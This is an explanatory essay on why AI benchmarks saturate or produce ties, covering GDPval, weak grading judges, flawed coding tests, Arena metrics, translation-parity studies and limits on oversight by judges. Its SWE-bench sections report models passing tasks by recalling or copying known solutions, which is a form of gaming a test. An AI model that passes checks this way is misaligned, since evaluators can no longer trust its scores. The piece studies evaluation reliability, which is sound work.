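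The grading form may have affected the scores. OpenAI labels some scores "ties allowed" and others "no ties", without explaining the difference. The "no ties" scores are 37.1%, 61.0% and 67.6% for the three models in the table. The threshold model predicts 37.1%, 60.7% and 67.4% if graders had been forced to choose. The close match suggests that OpenAI also collected or estimated forced choices. If so, the graders' choices in the comparisons that GPT-5.2 Thinking tied would have split about 53 to 47 in its favor, which means they had almost no consistent preference.

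GPT-5.2 Pro, the stronger of the two newer models, tied less often than GPT-5.2 Thinking, so ties do not always increase with ability. Its wins and ties total 74.1%, which is consistent with the roughly 74% that *GDPval* reported for the top model at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

Scores have risen since then, but the published totals combine wins and ties, so they don't show whether ties have risen too. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported wins plus ties of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public GDPval leaderboard reports the win rate separately from wins plus ties. Epoch AI's own chart uses the win rate by default, which is the better measure for tracking whether experts prefer the AI's work.

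### Whether the score has an upper limit

As long as professionals' work remains the standard, GDPval scores can't exceed 100%, and GPT-5.5 has only 15 points left to gain. Patwardhan and colleagues say the benchmark has no "upper limit", because it measures a win rate and evaluators can replace the professionals' work with that of stronger and stronger models.

The practical ceiling may be even lower. If experts pick the better work 82% of the time, a model that outdoes the professional on every task will win only 82% of comparisons. Experts should make fewer mistakes as the gap in quality widens, so the ceiling can rise, but their errors can make further progress by the best models hard to see.

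The top scores on GDPval are already hard to tell apart. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and the Pro versions of both scored between 82.0% and 84.9%. If OpenAI made as many comparisons as in the first round, each score has a margin of error of between 1.6 and 4.7 points either way, depending on how closely verdicts on the same task are related, so the four models may be statistically tied. GPT-5.5 Pro scored slightly below GPT-5.5, although it did better on tests of difficult mathematics and finding information online.

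Using a stronger model's work as the standard would give new models room to raise their scores again. An evenly matched model would score 50%, and enough comparisons would reveal even a small lead. But the score would no longer measure AI against professionals, and the experts would have to choose between two pieces of work that may both be better than their own. Scores could keep rising as long as someone supplied a stronger model to compare against, but the experts might not be able to keep recognizing the better work.

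Some evaluators already rely less on GDPval. In April 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis included its own version, GDPval-AA, in its main index of AI ability. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GDPval-AA among additional evaluations, and the index uses three other tests of knowledge work. This change is consistent with the benchmark becoming less useful for separating the best models, but a testing firm could also make it to cut costs or cover different kinds of work.

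## Benchmark saturation and errors in automatic grading

Many AI benchmarks are graded with an answer key or a program, so no judge compares two answers. These tests have no tie votes, but once the best models get almost everything right, their scores become statistically tied. Researchers can check individual answers to see whether the scores drew level because the models became equally good or because the grading was faulty.

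Suppose two models take a test of 500 questions. Both pass the same 480 and both fail the same 8. Of the other 12, model A passes 8 and model B passes 4, so A leads by 97.6% to 96.8%. That lead could easily be luck, since a fair coin tossed 12 times will split 8 to 4 or more unevenly about 39% of the time. It could also come from bad grading. If the grader wrongly rejected three of B's answers and wrongly accepted two of A's, then B really got 487 right and A got 486. Five mistakes in 1,000 gradings would be enough to reverse the order. The same five mistakes would hardly matter on a harder test where one model led by 50 questions.

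### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks, most of them tests that AI companies cite when they release models. For each benchmark, they took the highest score, $s_1$, and the fifth-highest, $s_5$, and calculated

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right),$$

where $SE$ is the standard error of the gap, a measure of how far chance typically shifts it. The index is 1 when the top five models score the same, and it falls toward 0 as the gap outgrows the noise. It was at least 0.7 on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which is the basis for the finding that nearly half are saturated. On 14 of them it was at least 0.9.

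The index does not measure how close the models are to full marks. LiveBench, which its creators update regularly to keep questions from leaking, has an index of 0.99, although the top models score about 79%. Under Akhtar and colleagues' own definition, this is stagnation, so on at least one of the 29 benchmarks the models are level but have not mastered the task.

The count also depends on an assumption about noise. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of $n$ questions as though it had only $\sqrt{n}$. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Treating the 500 problems as about 22 gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92, or "very high" saturation. Using all 500 gives a standard error of 0.7 points and an index of 0.14, which they classify as "low", even though a one-point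 gap would still not be statistically significant. When they recalculated the index with full test sizes, the benchmarks ranked in a similar order (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the count.

Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often, with a share of 54.5% among those more than five years old and 42.9% among those released in the past two years. This trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age and test size were the two most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues analyzed all the factors together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index for the same gap.

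Benchmarks compiled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Some, such as the reasoning test ARC-AGI, still distinguished the top models after years of use. Expert curation may help because experts write harder questions, but the evidence is limited. Benchmarks written by crowdworkers tend to be older, so it is hard to separate the effect of the writers from the effect of age.

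Keeping the test questions secret made no detectable difference. Secrecy ought to help if models do well by memorizing published questions, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation, about one of the four would be saturated instead of two, a difference too small to notice. The survey is therefore good evidence that secrecy doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will avoid saturation for long, but weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. The comparison of formats is better balanced, and the 31 benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as the 28 with multiple-choice or similar formats.

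A benchmark can be replaced quickly. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, had a saturation index of only 0.22 in the survey, and the first- and fifth-ranked models were 11.4 points apart. Artificial Analysis now lists the full exam as a legacy evaluation, along with MATH-500, and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented defects, such as wrong answers in the key or questions that had leaked into training data. These benchmarks were saturated more often, but they were also older on average. The index cannot show whether the top models tie because they have learned everything the test covers or because the remaining points depend on defective questions or answers. Someone has to check the grading to find out.

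### One mathematics test, two judges

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) audited Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 competition problems. A mathematician read every problem twice, corrected those that could be fixed and set aside 247 that a simple answer key can't grade, such as problems that asked for a proof or referred to a missing picture.

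Five models then solved the remaining 4,181 problems, and two model judges compared each final answer with the reference answer. The judges were Omni-Judge, which the benchmark's creators had trained for this purpose, and GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
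| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

When Omni-Judge grades the answers, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are tied. When GPT-5 mini grades the same answers, Gemini 3 Pro leads by more than five points and takes first place overall.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed, to find out which judge was right. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where both the problem and the reference answer were sound. That rate applies only to disagreements, and the judges agreed on most answers. Across the whole test, the audit implies that Omni-Judge misgraded roughly 7% of GPT-5's answers, plus any that both judges got wrong.

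Most of the errors were failures to recognize that two answers were equivalent. For example, Omni-Judge marked GPT-5's answer of $\frac{3 + \sqrt{93}}{6}$ wrong, although it equals the reference answer, $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{93}}{6}$. Other cases were hard even for people. The reference answer to one problem was the sum $\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(n+1-i,\ 2i-1)$, which GPT-5 had reduced to $n(n+1)/3$, rounded up to a whole number. The two mathematicians used several AI models to help confirm that these are equal.

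GPT-5's score differed by only one point between the judges, even though they disagreed on 338 of its answers. Omni-Judge must have rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected, so its errors mostly canceled out. The similar scores therefore don't show that Omni-Judge graded GPT-5 well. Omni-Judge's errors on Gemini's answers did not cancel out, and Gemini's score fell by 6.5 points.

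The audit covered only GPT-5's answers, so Gemini's lead depends on whether GPT-5 mini graded Gemini's answers equally well. Favoritism toward a model from the same company probably doesn't explain the new ranking, since changing the judge helped Gemini far more than it helped GPT-5.

### How a judge limit can look like a task ceiling

If a grader rejects some correct answers, scores will stop rising before they reach 100%, and someone who sees only the scores may think that the models have got everything they can out of the test. Suppose a model answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly, and the grader rejects a share $f$ of correct answers and accepts a share $g$ of wrong ones. The recorded score is

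$$p(1-f) + (1-p)g.$$

With $f = 0.1$, a perfect model scores 90%. Akhtar and colleagues' method cannot detect this limit, because it estimates the ceiling as the highest score any model has reached.

When grading errors lower the highest achievable score, they hide a real lead only if they fall more heavily on the better model. If one model is right 98% of the time and another 94%, a grader that rejects 10% of each model's correct answers and accepts no wrong ones will give them scores of 88.2% and 84.6%, shrinking the gap only from 4 points to 3.6. If the same grader instead rejects 14% of the better model's correct answers and 10% of the other's, both models score between 84% and 85%.

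Ballon and colleagues argue that this becomes more likely as models improve, because harder problems need a more capable judge. Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter of the problems, and 12.0 points lower on the hardest quarter. The gaps for Claude and DeepSeek also grew with difficulty.

Ability can't be the whole explanation, though. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, Kimi came second, ahead of GPT-5, yet Omni-Judge did not penalize it. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored Kimi 3.9 points higher than GPT-5 mini did. The way a model writes its answers may matter as much as how hard the problems are. The five models' scores spanned 12 points under Omni-Judge and 11 under GPT-5 mini. So on this test, the weak judge put some models in the wrong order and created a false tie between two of them, but it did not pull all the scores together, and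 the leaderboard as a whole still seemed to distinguish the models.

A better judge does not help when the reference answer is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers $(m, n)$ such that $mn - 1$ divides $m^2 + n^2$. The reference answer lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many. For example, 9 and 2 work because $9 \times 2 - 1 = 17$ divides $81 + 4 = 85$. GPT-5 described the full set, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it didn't match the reference answer. A model that gave only the four listed pairs would have been marked correct.

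GPT-5 also lost points for refusing to guess. On 28 of the 61 problems that originally came with a picture, it replied that it lacked the information to solve them. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them wrong. If a benchmark contains many such problems, every model that declines to guess will fail them, and more capable models will not raise the top score.

To find out whether the grader or the task is limiting scores, evaluators can have experts recheck a sample of the answers the grader rejected. If most of the strongest models' rejected answers turn out to be correct, grading errors are holding the scores down. If most are wrong, the test can still measure further progress.

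### Coding tests that rejected working solutions

Checking code by running it might seem to avoid the problem of a weak judge. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a fault in a real software project and must fix it. The model passes only if the repaired code passes every hidden test. OpenAI released this set of 500 tasks in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and removed those with unfair tests or unclear instructions.

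By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

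The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", which was not in the instructions. A working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the instructions left out. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from an update that had fixed three faults.

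The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only three points above the record. Faulty tests caused many of the remaining failures, so someone who looked only at the scores might have wrongly concluded that coding models were running out of room to improve.

Models could get past this ceiling if they had seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible, worth about six points on the benchmark. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the instructions did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 referred to a version of the software in which that setting had appeared. OpenAI also got models from three companies, including its own, to reproduce original fixes or details of the task descriptions from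 memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen.

The audit covered 138 tasks that o3 often failed, so it was well suited to finding correct solutions that the tests had rejected, but not to finding wrong solutions that had passed. Its flaw rate does not apply to the other 362 tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. If all of these were impossible to pass, no model could score much above 70%, but the top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some models must therefore have passed broken tasks. One reason is that some tasks have tests that check too little and accept incomplete fixes. Engineers chose this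 as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026, because some models had copied the solution from the project's recorded history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, replacing the test raised OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 points to 76, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, so OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with the test, but Artificial Analysis had its own reason for removing it.

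In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, including a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score could reveal differences between models that the first one hides. For example, two models could each pass 405 of 500 tasks, 82 of which are broken. If the first passes 390 sound tasks and 15 broken ones, and the second passes 375 and 30, both score 81% overall, but the first leads by 93% to 90% on the sound tasks. The second model may have passed more broken tasks because it had memorized the answers.

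### Measures that gave no credit for avoiding mistakes

An evaluation can also stop separating the best systems because of its scoring rule, even if it grades every case correctly. Arena launched Agent Arena in June 2026 to rank AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. People bring their own work, the site assigns a model at random, and the ranking averages several measures of how the session went.

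Two of the original measures covered only what happened after something went wrong, not how often the agent made mistakes. "Steerability" was the share of users' corrections that the agent carried out successfully. "Bash recovery" was the number of further commands the agent needed after a command-line error.

Suppose two agents each run 1,000 commands. One makes 200 errors and the other makes 20, and both always fix an error with the next command. The old bash score would be the same for both agents.

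Scores of this kind also become noisier as agents improve, because there are fewer mistakes to measure. If an agent successfully carries out 80% of corrections, its score has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points after 200 corrections and about 18 points after 20. With the same number of sessions, the agents that need the fewest corrections would be the hardest to tell apart. They might even score worse than weaker agents if their remaining mistakes are the hardest to fix.

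Arena changed the steerability score on September 30, 2026, explaining that the newest models need fewer corrections and had received no credit for it. The new score covers every turn that Arena can judge, so getting something right the first time counts. On October 12, Arena replaced bash recovery with "bash reliability", the number of failures per command, which moved many models on the bash leaderboard. Arena did not report how many models had been tied under the old rules, so the change confirms the flaw but does not show how much it had reduced the separation between models.

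The October change also corrected errors in the grading. The old rules sometimes treated a search that found nothing as a failure, missed errors inside longer commands, and counted any later success as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the original error. Arena now has a model judge decide whether each command failed, so the new score depends on how well that judge recognizes failures.

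## Whether ties disappear when the questions or the judge change

To find out why two systems tie, an evaluator can change either the questions or the judge and keep the other fixed. If the same judge separates the systems on harder questions, the tie came from a task ceiling in the original questions. If a better judge separates them on the same answers, the tie came from the first judge's limits, as it did with Omni-Judge in the mathematics audit. If the systems still tie after both changes, that is evidence of parity, at least on the kinds of questions tried.

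Switching judges can unintentionally change the preferences being applied as well as the ability to tell answers apart. The new judge may therefore break a tie without detecting anything the first one missed.

### Harder questions

In November 2025, Arena launched Arena Expert, a leaderboard that uses only the 5.5% of prompts that stand out for their specificity and depth of reasoning. Its older category of hard prompts includes about a third. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the expert leaderboard with the general one, using data from December 1, 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 on general prompts and 1545 on expert prompts, while Grok 4.1 scored 1465 and 1440. Claude's expected share of the points against Grok was therefore 49% on general prompts and 65% on expert prompts.

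This looks like a task ceiling on the general prompts, but the person who writes a prompt on Arena also votes on the answers, so the expert leaderboard differs in both its questions and its judges. LMArena attributes the wider gaps to the judges, saying that experts have higher standards. Arena could separate the two effects by showing ordinary voters the answers to expert prompts. If they also preferred Claude by about 65 to 35, the harder questions would be enough to explain the gap.

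Claude and Grok are also an extreme pair. Of the 139 models in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most on expert prompts, 85 points, while Grok lost 25. The median change was a gain of 15 points for models that reason at length before answering and a loss of 9 for the others. Changes like these can create ties as well as break them. If a model that doesn't reason at length led one that does by 24 points on general prompts, the median changes would make them tie on expert prompts. The expert scores are also less certain because they are based on a twentieth of the votes, which makes their margins of error about four times as wide.

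LMArena reports scores but not tie rates for the two kinds of prompt, so its comparison doesn't show whether expert prompts produce fewer tie votes. Tang and colleagues linked easy questions to ties, which suggests that they should. For questions that need a web search, *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) counted 20.5% ties and 11.4% both-bad votes in 5,103 single-question battles between models that search the web. The 32% total matches Chatbot Arena's in early 2025, but plain ties make up more of it.

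An older experiment in *Chatbot Arena* kept the models and the judge the same while varying the topic. GPT-4-turbo compared answers from GPT-4 and the weaker Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts per topic. GPT-4's win rate was 96.7% on programming games in Python, 73.3% on database queries and 58.3% on planning trips. With only 30 prompts, the last figure has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the two models were statistically tied on planning trips despite the large gap on Python games. The change of topic may not explain the whole difference, since GPT-4-turbo may be better at judging code than itineraries.

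### The dispute over human parity in translation

Researchers have tested this more fully in machine translation, changing the texts, the judges and the context in turn. In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had matched professional translators. Bilingual crowd workers read single sentences in random order and scored each translation from 0 to 100 against the Chinese original. The best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5. The difference was not statistically significant, which met the researchers' definition of human parity.

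This was a statistical tie, and the crowd workers could not vote for a tie. In three further samples of sentences, the professional translation scored 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than the best machine system. None of these differences was significant either, but all three favored the human, so a larger study might have found a significant one.

Microsoft released its data, and two groups re-examined the claim within months. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare human and machine versions side by side, with ties allowed. The translators judged both single sentences and whole news articles, which averaged eight sentences. One group of translators saw the Chinese source and judged accuracy, while another saw only the English and judged fluency.

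| Judged for | Shown | Machine better | Tie | Human better | Human share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% | 46% |
| Accuracy | Articles | 37% | 11% | 52% | 58% |
| Fluency | Sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% | 62% |
| Fluency | Articles | 22% | 29% | 50% | 69% |

The professionals also could not reliably separate human from machine translation when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translation when they saw whole articles. Only two translators' accuracy verdicts on sentences counted, because the others had already seen the full articles, but those two shifted just as far, from 46% to 58%. So the extra context probably made the difference. In one article, the human translator called a phone app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat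 mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. This inconsistency is hard to notice one sentence at a time.

The statistical tie disappeared, but tie votes did not become less common. For fluency they rose from 17% to 29%, partly because different people were judging. Only two translators' fluency verdicts on sentences counted. One declared just 4 ties in 104 comparisons and did not contribute to the results for articles. The other declared ties on 31% of sentences and 16% of articles. With so few judges, the tie rate depends heavily on who they are.

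Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that about half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. Their five judges did not significantly prefer either the human or the machine translations of these sentences, but they clearly preferred the human translations of sentences originally written in Chinese. Toral and colleagues also reanalyzed the crowd workers' original scores for this second group and found a small but significant human lead. The simpler sentences had therefore hidden a difference that even the original judges could detect.

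They also compared judges on the same translations. Two professional translators rated the human version 1.05 points above Microsoft's system on a skill-rating scale. Three bilingual researchers rated it only 0.38 points above, which was not a significant difference. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did (0.254 against 0.130, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Better judges thus broke a statistical tie without any change in the translations, although two professionals are a very small sample.

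Neither study had an answer key. Läubli and colleagues assumed that professional translation was still better, so they counted a judge who preferred it as more discerning. Some of that preference could have been about style.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, made the standard more explicit by having professionals mark every error in translations from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual competition. Most minor errors counted for 1 point and most major ones for 5. In the original Chinese–English evaluation, crowd workers had ranked a human translation last of nine. The professionals ranked it second of ten, behind another human translation, and gave it an average of 3.6 error points per segment, compared with 5.0 for the best machine system.

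The change came partly from who gave the ratings, and not only from marking errors. When both groups gave simple ratings from 0 to 6, crowd workers ranked the same translation seventh and professionals ranked it second. Because of their limits, the crowd workers put the translations in the wrong order, without an obvious tie.

Machine translations have since overtaken many of the human ones in these competitions. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that when professionals marked the errors at WMT, the human translation ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of three in 2024. In 2025 the organizers chose difficult texts and had professionals judge the translations in context. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15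 language pairs.

The corrected result of 2018 therefore held for only a few years. A WMT ranking also compares machines with just one or two human translations, which may be poor. The result depends on the kind of text too. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), most participants were pleasantly surprised by the AI versions but generally preferred the human ones. At WMT in 2025, literary texts were the easiest for machines, but the English text was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site.

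Harder texts are also harder to judge. Discussing the 2025 results with the translation news outlet Slator, Alon Lavie said that even human evaluators miss different subsets of the errors. Measuring how many they miss requires texts whose errors are already known.

### Pairs with a planted flaw

An evaluator can create such texts by copying a good answer and adding one deliberate flaw to the copy, then show both versions to the judge in random order. A judge that declares a tie has either missed the flaw or given it no weight. The evaluator should mix these pairs with ordinary ones, so that the planted flaws don't stand out, and count the misses separately for each kind of flaw.

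Läubli and colleagues used a crude version to check that their translators were paying attention. They turned one of the two translations into nonsense by shuffling most of its words. The translators missed 1 of 40 such articles and 5 of 128 such sentences, each time by voting for a tie. This check is good at catching careless judges but doesn't show what judges overlook when they are paying attention.

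The flaws in *REBEAL* are more varied, ranging from typos to reversed meanings and wrong names. One example credits a painting by Vicente Siso to Pablo Picasso. For each of three languages, two native speakers compared 300 pairs of clean and flawed translations while able to see the English source. They preferred the clean version 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties.

Automatic metrics did much worse on wrong names. They score a machine translation by comparing it with a human reference, so a flawed reference should normally lower the score. When the researchers put wrong names in the reference, the two most robust metrics gave a higher score in 23% and 27% of cases, and two older ones did so in at least 95%. In a ranking of nine translation systems, wrong names reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs.

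Although the human result was near-perfect, people may miss more of these errors in ordinary work. The two versions were often identical except for the flaw, so comparing them made it easy to find, whereas two real answers may differ in every sentence.

A more realistic test is to add the flaw to one of two different answers. Suppose judges split evenly between two models' summaries of a contract, and the evaluator then deletes the termination clause from the first summary. If new judges still split evenly, they either don't notice the omission or don't think it matters. If only 20% now prefer the first summary, most of the judges notice the omission and think it matters.

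An evaluator should report the share of flaws caught, because overall agreement can hide a failure to catch them. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tests model judges as checkers of BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences that differ in a point of grammar. About 5.5% of the pairs should have been flagged, so a checker that never flagged anything would agree with the majority of human judges on 94.5% of pairs. The model judges agreed with that majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the problem pairs, while a single person found 47%.

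The number of planted flaws matters too. If a judge catches all 100 flaws, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. That might be acceptable for typos but not for wrong drug doses.

### Estimating a judge's errors from a few human labels

Planted flaws may not resemble the mistakes that AI systems really make. An evaluator can also have experts label a small random sample of real answers, then use it to correct a model judge's verdicts on thousands of others. Suppose a share $\theta$ of the answers are faulty, and the judge flags a share $T$ of the faulty answers and a share $F$ of the sound ones. The share of all answers that it flags is

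$$q = \theta T + (1-\theta)F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{q - F}{T - F}.$$

If the judge flags 20% of answers, and in the expert sample it catches 80% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, then about 14% of answers are really faulty. But the expert sample may contain few faulty answers. If it has only 20 and the judge catches 16, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, and that uncertainty alone means the share of faulty answers could be between 12% and 21%.

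*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this uncertainty by estimating all three quantities together, from the expert labels and the judge's other verdicts. The method restricts $T$ and $F$ to a range that the expert labels make plausible, which can bias the estimate slightly but makes it less erratic. In the paper's tests, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% relative to similar methods. A version that estimates error rates separately for each level of the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

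To apply this to ties, an evaluator could count a pair as "faulty" when experts see a clear difference between the answers. $T$ would be the share of those pairs on which the judge names the better answer, and $F$ the share of the other pairs on which it names a winner anyway. A rise in ties together with a fall in $T$ would be direct evidence of a limit in the judge. The evaluator would need to re-estimate $T$ for each new generation of models, since a judge that compared last year's answers accurately may be less accurate on this year's.

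The experts should label a random sample, not just the cases that look interesting. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) adds that developers should adjust the judge on separate data, and should discard its scores if their squared correlation with the human labels is below 0.2 (a correlation below about 0.45). Developers can then either rely on the human labels alone or improve the judge and test it again on new data.

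More than one person also needs to judge some of the items, since a model can be expected to agree with people only about as well as they agree with one another. *AltRA-Test* (2026) compares agreement among people with agreement in panels that include the model, and does not require the same people to label every item. It recommends the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because an uninformative model can pass when people barely agree.

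That minimum could be hard to meet when the work being compared is of similar quality. Agreement among the professionals in Läubli and colleagues' study was between 0.13 and 0.14 in three of four conditions and 0.32 in the other. The measures may not be identical, but these figures suggest that human judges may agree too little to validate a model judge on the pairs where ties need explaining. More labels of the same kind would not solve this, so the evaluator would need better-informed experts, more context or pairs with a known answer.

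### Diagnosing a rise from 30% to 40%

These tests take very different amounts of effort, so it makes sense to run the easiest ones first. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) use a similar sequence in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* to choose judges for an AI coach for dental hygiene students, with a decision rule for each stage. In an early check, they found that some answers had been cut off, which partly explained why one model seemed better. They have not yet carried out the final stage, a comparison with dental experts.

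Suppose that a voting site's tie rate, including both-bad votes, rises from 30% to 40% in a year. An evaluator could investigate in this order:

1. Check the sample size and the counting rule. With 1,000 votes in each year, the rise has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is probably real. With 100 votes in each, the margin is 13 points and it could be chance. Then separate the two kinds of vote. If plain ties went from 19% to 20% and both-bad votes from 11% to 20%, voters have mainly become less satisfied, as they did with unchanged models on Arena in 2024.

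2. Compare the same mix of questions and model pairs. If easy questions tie half of the time and others a fifth of the time, the overall rate will go from 30% to 40% when the share of easy questions doubles from one third to two thirds. Neither the models nor the judges need to have changed.

3. Show some of last year's pairs to this year's judges without telling them. If those pairs now tie 40% of the time, the judges or the voting page have changed. If they still tie 30% of the time, the cause lies in the new answers or questions.

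4. Look at how the decisive votes split. Suppose two models had a 30% tie rate and a 65 to 35 split last year. In the threshold model, the tie rate would rise only to 31% if the gap between them closed completely, or if judges stopped seeing it. A rise to 40% would need another cause as well, such as judges who are more reluctant to choose or answers that are more alike. This calculation is less reliable for votes pooled from many different questions.

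5. Give a sample of the tied pairs to better judges, with more time, full context and reference material. If two experts must each pick a winner in 200 pairs, coin flips would make them agree on about 100, and rarely on more than 114. If they agree on 150, many of the ties probably hid a difference that the original judges missed. The experts should also name specific errors, since they might agree only because both like longer answers.

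6. Plant the same kinds of flaws in old and new answers. If the original judges miss 10% of the flaws in last year's answers and 25% in this year's, they are finding the new answers harder to check. If they miss 10% in both, the extra ties probably reflect smaller differences or matters of taste, at least for errors of the kinds planted.

7. Have the same judges compare the systems on harder questions, again with some planted flaws. If the systems separate and the judges catch the flaws, the old questions had reached a task ceiling. If the systems still tie and the judges catch the flaws, that is evidence of parity. If the judges miss the flaws, the harder questions have exceeded their ability, and a tie is no evidence of parity.

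If the judge is a model, order-swap tests belong alongside the third check.

Even after all seven checks, failing to find a difference does not prove that the systems are equal. The evaluator should decide in advance how large a lead would matter, then collect enough votes to rule out a lead of that size. An even split among 2,400 decisive votes has a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which rules out a lead of more than about 14 points on the Arena scale.

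## Overseeing work that exceeds the judge's ability

The last step of the warning-sign argument is that oversight weakens when judges reach their limit. If the checks above confirm that they have, how much oversight weakens depends on whether the judges need to pick the better of two good answers or reject an answer that is false or dangerous.

### Ranking good answers and rejecting bad ones

In the threshold model, suppose that two good answers differ by 0.1 units of quality, that a dangerous error lowers quality by 3 units, and that the judge's noise is 1. If the judge must choose, it picks the better of the two good answers only 54% of the time, but it prefers a sound answer to a dangerous one 99.9% of the time. If the answers become harder to follow and the noise doubles, the judge still picks the better of the good answers 52% of the time, but it prefers the dangerous answer about once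 in 15 comparisons, up from once in 740. Comparisons between two good answers would barely reveal this decline in the judge's ability to reject dangerous ones.

Human judges of translations fit the reassuring case in this example. Native speakers in one study caught nearly every planted error, although professional translators in another hardly agreed on which of two good translations was better.

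A judge can also rank two answers correctly but fail to detect that both should be rejected. If two answers about a medicine omit the same dangerous interaction, a judge without knowledge of that interaction may still correctly prefer the clearer answer.

*EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on executive decisions, describes a milder case. Scores from a model judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, correlated better with human evaluators' scores than the humans' scores did with one another. But the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst, and this exaggerated spread contributed to the high correlation. A judge like this may rank systems sensibly, but accepting or rejecting an answer depends on how good the answer is, and the judge got that wrong for the best and worst models.

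### How many expert labels a judge can save

Oversight also involves measuring how often a system is wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much a judge can help with this. In their setup, an expert gives each answer a true score of 1 or 0, which could mean right or wrong, or safe or unsafe. A judge costs less than an expert and also scores each answer 1 or 0, but may be mistaken. The goal is to estimate $b$, the share of the evaluated model's answers whose true score is 1.

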